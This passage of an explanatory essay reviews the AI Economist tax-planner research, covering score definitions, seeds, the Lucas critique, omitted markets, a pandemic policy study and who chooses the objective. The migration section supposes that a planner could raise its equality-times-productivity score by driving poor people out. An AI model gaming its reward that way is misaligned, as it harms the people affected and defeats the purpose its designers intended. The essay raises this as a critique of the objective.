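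The appendix instead defines productivity as total wealth, which is 50 times as large. The sample prompt gives a third kind of figure, a productivity per person of about 15, although its households have an average wealth of about 96,000 dollars.

Inflation also complicates the score, because the definitions include no adjustment for prices. At 8 per cent annual inflation, roughly the rate under TaxAgent, prices rise by 116 per cent over ten years. At 4 per cent, they rise by 48 per cent. Two economies with the same real wealth could therefore differ by 46 per cent in dollars. The Saez tax had the lowest inflation, so the lack of adjustment might have lowered its score. Inflation cannot explain all the results, because the untaxed economy had the highest long-run inflation and still came last.

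Percentage improvements over a baseline in the same economy avoid most of these problems, as long as the score is defined the same way for every system. They still depend on how unequal the economy was to begin with. Researchers could also report what share of the gap a planner closes between the untaxed score and the best known score for that economy, but the best known score may be well below the true maximum.

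### Different outcomes with the same score

Within a single economy, very different outcomes can have the same product:

| Outcome | Coins held by the four agents | Total coins | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 40, 100, 240 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 |
| B | 35, 45, 45, 75 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |
| C | 20, 60, 60, 60 | 200 | 0.8 | 160 |

Outcome A has twice as many coins as B and half as much equality. Differences of this kind are common in practice. Yang and colleagues' planner beat the US rates with more productivity but less equality, while Zhang and colleagues' planner beat PPO with more equality and about the same productivity. Both groups could report a better trade-off, but someone who cared mainly about equality would prefer the US rates to Yang and colleagues' planner.

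Publishing equality and productivity separately would distinguish A from B, but not B from C. The poorest agent has 35 coins in B and 20 in C, where the other three have equal amounts. Someone who wants to help the poorest would choose B, but they would need each agent's holdings to see why.

Even the holdings leave out labour, so two tax policies could both lead to outcome B with very different amounts of work.

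### What to publish with the score

Useful results would therefore include equality and productivity, the holdings and labour of each agent or income group, and the exact formula for the score. They would also state whether the tax-setter was trained on the score, told about it or given some other goal. Three studies scored their systems on the product, and the next table shows what each published.

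| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the product | Reward and score | Score; reward unclear | Score only |
| Both factors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution | Income by skill level | No | No |
| Work done | Gathering, trading and building | No | Unemployment rate |
| Training or simulation runs | 4 | 3 | Not stated |

The number of runs matters because learned tax policies vary from one random seed to the next. Suppose each planner's scores typically differ from their average by 5 per cent. The difference between two planners' averages would then have to be about 11 per cent to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level with three runs each, but only about 5 per cent with ten. The original leads of 16 and 12 per cent came from ten seeds, and a study with three could easily miss a real advantage of that size.

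Researchers should also use different seeds to tune their settings and to run the final comparison. In one Escape Room experiment, the standard planner succeeded in only one of eight runs, and Yang and colleagues found that this run used the seed they had tuned it on. Results for individual runs are worth publishing too, since an average would have hidden the sudden collapse of one of their tax planners.

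Computing time has been one reason for using few seeds, but it is becoming less of an obstacle. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026), a simulator for standard macroeconomic models with learning households, cuts training from hours to tens of seconds and can handle 200,000 households in one run. One of its experiments uses ten seeds for each setting. The simulator does not set taxes, and Gather-Trade-Build's map and market may be harder to speed up. A similar speedup there would make it practical to retrain the agents under every finished tax policy and repeat the whole comparison with dozens of seeds.

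## What a simulated optimum can say about real tax policy

In Gather-Trade-Build, the planner found tax schedules that scored higher than the standard ones. To conclude that a similar schedule would serve a country well, a government would have to accept four further claims:

- People respond to taxes as the agents do.
- The simulation contains everything that has a large effect on the best rates.
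- The result holds for millions of workers and for other parameter values.
- Equality times productivity is the right goal.

The experiment with human players tested only the first claim, and only weakly.

### How closely taxpayers resemble the agents

After a million training episodes, the agents are very good at pursuing their own utility. *Can AI model economic choices?*, from the Brookings Institution, calls such agents "preternaturally rational" and points out that the human players often ended up with less utility, even with advice on the screen. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review co-written by David Parkes of the original team, adds that people rely on rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains and react to how a choice is presented.

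Such habits could make a learned schedule less effective. In the earlier example with high middle rates, an agent earning 300 coins had good reason to keep building because it paid only 10 per cent tax on its next coin. A person who looked only at the total bill would see a tax of about 30 per cent and might cut back on work as much as under a flat tax at that rate, in which case the schedule would lose its main advantage.

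The researchers defend modelling people as rational agents on the grounds that tax decisions are repeated and have high stakes. This argument is most convincing for rich people, who can pay an adviser to work out their marginal rate. It is less convincing for everyone else, because the agents trained under a huge number of tax schedules and most people live under only a few.

Even perfectly rational people may value money and rest differently from the agents. Suppose two countries have the same untaxed incomes as the earlier flat-tax example, 200 coins with an equality index of 0.4. The income elasticity is 0.25 in one country and 0.87 in the other. The higher figure is the researchers' estimate for the four-agent economy.

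| | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| Best flat rate | 67% | 22% |
| Product without taxes | 80 | 80 |
| Product at a rate of 22% | 100 | 86 |
| Product at a rate of 67% | 122 | 62 |

A planner trained on workers like those in the first country would set a rate of 67 per cent. In the second country, that rate would leave the product of equality and productivity 23 per cent below its untaxed level. Using the second country's rate of 22 per cent in the first country would be less harmful, because the product would still be higher than with no tax.

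The agents probably respond to taxes more strongly than Americans do. According to Brookings, in the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center's model people report slightly less income as marginal rates rise, and high earners respond more. The agents' elasticity of 0.87 implies a far stronger response. If the Tax Policy Center is roughly right, the planner's rates are too low for the United States, other things being equal.

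A researcher with data only on untaxed incomes could not tell the two countries apart. Similarly, Gather-Trade-Build's rough match with the American income distribution does not show that its agents would react to a tax change as Americans would.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated from past data can stop holding when a government changes its policy, because people change their behaviour. If builders have built 20 houses a year at a tax rate of 10 per cent, a forecaster who expects 20 houses at 30 per cent will overestimate the revenue if the higher rate leads them to build fewer. Economists usually respond to this critique by modelling people's preferences, skills and opportunities, which they hope a new policy will not change, and deriving behaviour from them.

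The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* begins its list of the method's advantages with the claim that "It does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the agents adapt together with the tax policy. This is correct for behaviour inside the simulation. Nobody specified how many houses an agent builds at each tax rate, so the planner has to learn it and keep relearning it.

The agents adapt only within the preferences, skills and available actions that the researchers chose. The researchers set the utility exponent at 0.23 and the labour needed to build a house at 2.1 units, rather than estimating them from data about people. Because skills are fixed, the simulation cannot show whether high taxes would lead fewer people to train as builders. The agents also cannot respond in ways outside their 50 actions, such as by setting up a company to receive their income.

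Lucas criticised models that economists had fitted to real data and used for forecasts. Gather-Trade-Build avoids part of this critique because it doesn't forecast any real economy.

The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* claims more broadly in its abstract that the approach "does not make use of economic modeling assumptions". Rawat helps explain this claim by describing how the two fields use the word "model" differently. Economists use it for a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and a type of equilibrium, while reinforcement learning researchers use it for a rule that determines what happens next and what reward follows. The planner starts without an economist's model, but it learns everything from a simulated world whose rules are full of economic assumptions. Rawat lists reliance on accurate simulators as one of the limits on reinforcement learning's success.

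Researchers could instead train the agents to imitate real people. However, as *Deep mechanism design* explains, designers need a good model of people to find a good policy, yet they can observe people only under policies already in use. One research team recorded people's choices in a small redistribution game under a random policy, trained models to imitate the players, designed a better policy for the imitations, tested it on new players and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, their policy was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people. A country cannot test seven tax systems on seven fresh populations, although past reforms and regional differences provide some of the same information.

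### A simulation fitted to real data

The original team came closer to real policy with a study of COVID-19, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021). They applied two-level learning to a simulation fitted to American data on the pandemic and unemployment. The federal government, as the planner, chose how much to pay citizens directly, and the 50 states and Washington, D.C., as the agents, chose how strictly to restrict public life. Each government maximised its own weighted combination of health and economic results.

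The researchers ran the learned policies and the actual ones in the same simulation, up to the end of April 2021. Federal welfare was 4.7 per cent higher under the learned policies, and welfare rose for 33 of the 51 state-level governments. The learned policies also led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment.

Trott and colleagues also varied how strongly unemployment and infections responded to restrictions. The learned policies kept their lead in most cases, but not when the responses were very different from the fitted ones. This is a useful test of a simulated optimum, but the 2022 tax article leaves robustness to gaps between simulation and reality for future research.

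But the fitted model is more exposed to the Lucas critique than Gather-Trade-Build. Its state governments adapt to federal payments, but its citizens do not adapt to anything. A given level of restriction always produces the same unemployment and infection rate, whereas real people may tire of restrictions and stop complying. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they lack the data to rule out spurious correlations in the fitted relationships. They also trained policies that start in March 2020 on data from the whole of that year, which no government could have had at the time.

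Some later tax simulations also use real data. *LLM Economist*, for example, bases its personas on census statistics. This makes the mix of people more realistic but does not establish how each person would respond to a tax. *Economic Simulations with AI*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, describes a more relevant check, comparing simulated behaviour with historical outcomes and the judgement of human experts.

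Researchers could test an income tax simulation by training agents under the rates that applied before an actual reform, introducing the new rates, and comparing the predicted change in incomes with the real one. A large error would be a strong reason to distrust the simulation, while a small one would support using it for reforms of similar size, but not for an irregular schedule no country has tried.

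### What the simulated economy leaves out

Brookings lists employment, housing, education, finance, and care for children and the elderly among the markets that a realistic simulation would need. The omissions do not all shift the best tax rates in the same direction.

**Capital.** Coins in Gather-Trade-Build earn no return. In a real economy, taxing investment income may reduce saving and, eventually, wages, which is a reason for lower rates. But ownership of capital also makes incomes more unequal, which strengthens the case for redistribution. Where the law taxes capital gains more lightly than wages, business owners can take their pay as gains, so a high rate on wages raises less revenue than it would in the simulation.

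The simulated agents have no employers and sell houses at a fixed price to buyers outside the simulation. In a real economy, if one builder cuts back, a competitor may take over some of the customers, so less output is lost. Some high pay may also come from hard bargaining at the expense of colleagues or shareholders, and discouraging that does little harm to society. Both effects favour higher tax rates at the top. But firms that can move their investment abroad give a reason for caution.

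The simulated agents cannot hide income. People who can hide income have more reason to do so when rates are high, which lowers the optimal rates. A government could also respond with more audits, which the planner cannot do. Hidden income would distort the objective too, because the equality index would count a successful evader as poor.

Real governments spend much of their revenue on schools, courts, roads and other services instead of returning it all in cash. Higher taxes may partly pay for themselves if this spending makes people more productive, but even moderate taxes may be too high if it is wasteful. In either case, total coins would no longer measure what the tax bought.

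If inequality is measured between individuals, a couple in which one partner earns 100 coins and the other nothing would count as extremely unequal, even if they share everything. A planner that relied on this measure would overestimate the need to redistribute. Two households with equal incomes can also have very different needs if only one has children, so the best tax would depend on family size as well as income.

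Agents in the simulation cannot emigrate. If high rates drive skilled people abroad, the country loses all the tax they would have paid, so the best rates are lower than they would be without migration. Migration also exposes a fault in the objective that doesn't show when the population is fixed. The table starts from the earlier group of four.

| Change | Coins held | Equality | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
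| None | 10, 20, 30, 140 | 0.33 | 66.7 |
| The richest agent leaves | 10, 20, 30 | 0.67 | 40 |
| The poorest agent leaves | 20, 30, 140 | 0.37 | 70 |
| A penniless agent arrives | 0, 10, 20, 30, 140 | 0.25 | 50 |

The product of equality and productivity rises when the poorest agent leaves and falls by a quarter when a penniless agent arrives, even though the other agents have as many coins as before. A planner whose policies affected migration could therefore raise its score by driving poor people out. Using the product per person would strengthen this incentive, since the score would rise from 16.7 to 23.3 when the poorest agent left.

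### From ten workers to a country

The particular rates are unlikely to carry over to a whole country. The planner learned different schedules for different maps and starting places, and a country differs from Gather-Trade-Build far more than two maps differ from each other. *Deep mechanism design* notes that even with an explicit formula, the best rates can range from about 20 to 80 per cent depending on the assumed elasticity.

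The finding that a high tax on the main builder reduces the gatherers' sales is more likely to hold in a real economy. With thousands of builders, no single one would affect the price of wood. But they would all face the same high rate, so their total demand could still fall. Imports, exports and other uses for wood might reduce the effect on gatherers. Measuring the remaining effect would require data on actual tax changes.

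The comparison with Saez's formula is most useful as a counterexample. A single simulation is enough to show that a formula derived without trade can fail in an economy with trade, even if the simulated agents do not resemble people. This gives economists a reason to measure how taxes on high earners affect the incomes of their suppliers, but it does not tell them what rates to set.

### What the researchers and outside experts concluded

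The researchers advise against using their results directly. The 2020 version of *The AI Economist* says they "do not endorse the particular tax schedule" for the real economy, though they hope that such planners could become a new tool for governments. It lists among its limitations the small size of the simulated economy, the simple model of skill and the agents' lack of concern for others. The 2022 version calls the results a first step and "not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". Trott and colleagues also do not endorse the policies in their pandemic study, which they describe as "descriptive, not normative".

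Salesforce was less careful in its post announcing the 2022 article, where it called the simulation results "a solid indication that AI-designed policies are more effective than traditional economic methods". That claim is about policy methods in general, but the evidence comes from comparing tax rules in one family of simulated economies.

Brookings considers the work a "compelling proof-of-concept" whose first results are "not destined for the U.S. Code of Law". It finds the simulated workers more interesting than the planner. The Tax Policy Center's model can already calculate the tax bill of each person in a large set of anonymised returns, with thousands of adjustable inputs. But it takes its assumptions about how people respond to taxes from earlier studies, so it is fairly accurate for small changes to current policy and much harder to trust for large ones. Brookings suggests that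 learned behaviour could improve on these assumptions, perhaps in 20 years, if researchers can build a realistic economy and make the agents more human.

The difficulty with this proposal is that large reforms also have the least data to check the agents against. Brookings mentions another use that seems achievable sooner, letting agents search a proposed tax law for loopholes. The agents' extreme rationality is an advantage there, because a single clever adviser can sell the same loophole to thousands of clients.

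A tax policy that is optimal in simulation may also be politically unacceptable. *Deep mechanism design* describes the learned rates as above 50 per cent at all income levels and as high as 80 per cent on lower incomes, and doubts that such a policy would be "politically palatable". The 2022 article reports that the planner in the four-agent economy kept rates low in several brackets, so this description may refer to another experiment. An unpopular tax can still be a good one, but it will not achieve much if the next government repeals it, and no planner in these studies takes that risk into account.

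Public-finance economists do not seem to have published detailed assessments of this work. The 2020 paper acknowledges discussions with Thomas Piketty and Stefanie Stantcheva, two prominent tax researchers, but this does not mean that they approved of the results. The lack of assessments matters because public-finance economists would be well placed to judge the version of the Saez tax used as a baseline.

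No government is publicly known to have used such a planner to set taxes. In June 2025, *Deep mechanism design* described research on policies designed by neural networks as largely at the proof-of-concept stage. In March 2026, Rawat covered practical uses of reinforcement learning in areas such as recommendations, pricing, advertising auctions and inventory, but treated policy design as part of macroeconomic modelling.

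### Who may choose the objective

Before training began, the researchers chose equality times total income as the planner's objective. That choice fixes how much output the planner will give up for more equality, which is a large part of what political parties disagree about in tax policy.

In the pandemic study, federal payments under the learned policy depended heavily on how much weight the government gave health relative to the economy. With the default weights, the government paid out 35 billion dollars on average. When Trott and colleagues quadrupled the relative weight on health, the payments rose to 4.4 trillion dollars. The actual figure was 630 billion. The simulation can't determine which weight is right, and the researchers say that real use would require input from representative stakeholders.

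The 2020 tax paper expresses hope for an "objective study" of economic policies and a more fact-based discussion. This is reasonable where the dispute is about facts, such as how much revenue a higher top rate would raise. But such study does not settle how much that revenue is worth to the people who receive it. A government that presented the planner's rates as the neutral result of a calculation would be hiding the political choice made in defining the reward.

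Supporters can reply that the choice of how to weigh equality against productivity is at least written down. Politicians seldom state exactly how much output they would give up for more equality. Anyone can read the planner's formula, object to it and train a planner on a different one, and the researchers hope that open code will make policymaking more democratic in this way.

Making the formula public is a real advantage, but its consequences may not be obvious. Few people who like the sound of "equality times productivity" would guess that it gives no weight to the richest person's gains. A useful public debate would compare the incomes, working hours and tax bills that result from several objectives. People who disagree about justice can agree on a tax rate for different reasons, so requiring them to settle on one formula first could make compromise harder.

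The people affected could also choose between policies directly. *Deep mechanism design* describes an experiment in which a planner learned to win votes. Four players received coins in each round, often in unequal amounts, and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and the planner divided it among them. It rewarded players according to the share of their own coins they had contributed, and gave little back to those who contributed relatively little. It won more votes than several rules designed by the researchers and was more popular than human participants who acted as planners.

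Voting avoids the need for a formula like the product, but somebody still has to decide who votes and how to count the votes. The experiment used a simple majority, which can override a minority with a legitimate objection. The review also points out that democracy involves deliberation, institutions and representatives as well as votes. Participants who know that a planner is learning from them may also behave strategically to influence the policy.

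The researchers' ethics statements warn that somebody could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system", and that a simulation which underrepresents some groups could produce biased taxes. They recommend inspectable code and full transparency. Two outside reviewers, the law scholar Simon Chesterman and Lofred Madzou of the World Economic Forum, reviewed the risks of publication and agreed that the research was safe to publish. Their review was not an approval of the method for setting taxes. Open code would let critics check the formula and the simulated economy's rules, but they would have to rerun the training to find out whether a different objective or a small change to the simulated workers led to very different tax rates.

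The 2020 paper also says that richer data could allow taxes to be set for each individual, and calls for "robust debate" about this. The planner's objective would favour such a system because a tax on ability does not discourage work. A planner that could identify the most skilled people and charge each of them a fixed amount could redistribute more with less loss of output. In Gather-Trade-Build, the same schedule applies to everyone because the researchers imposed that rule. A government that wanted to keep the rule would also have to impose it, even if the planner could score higher without it.
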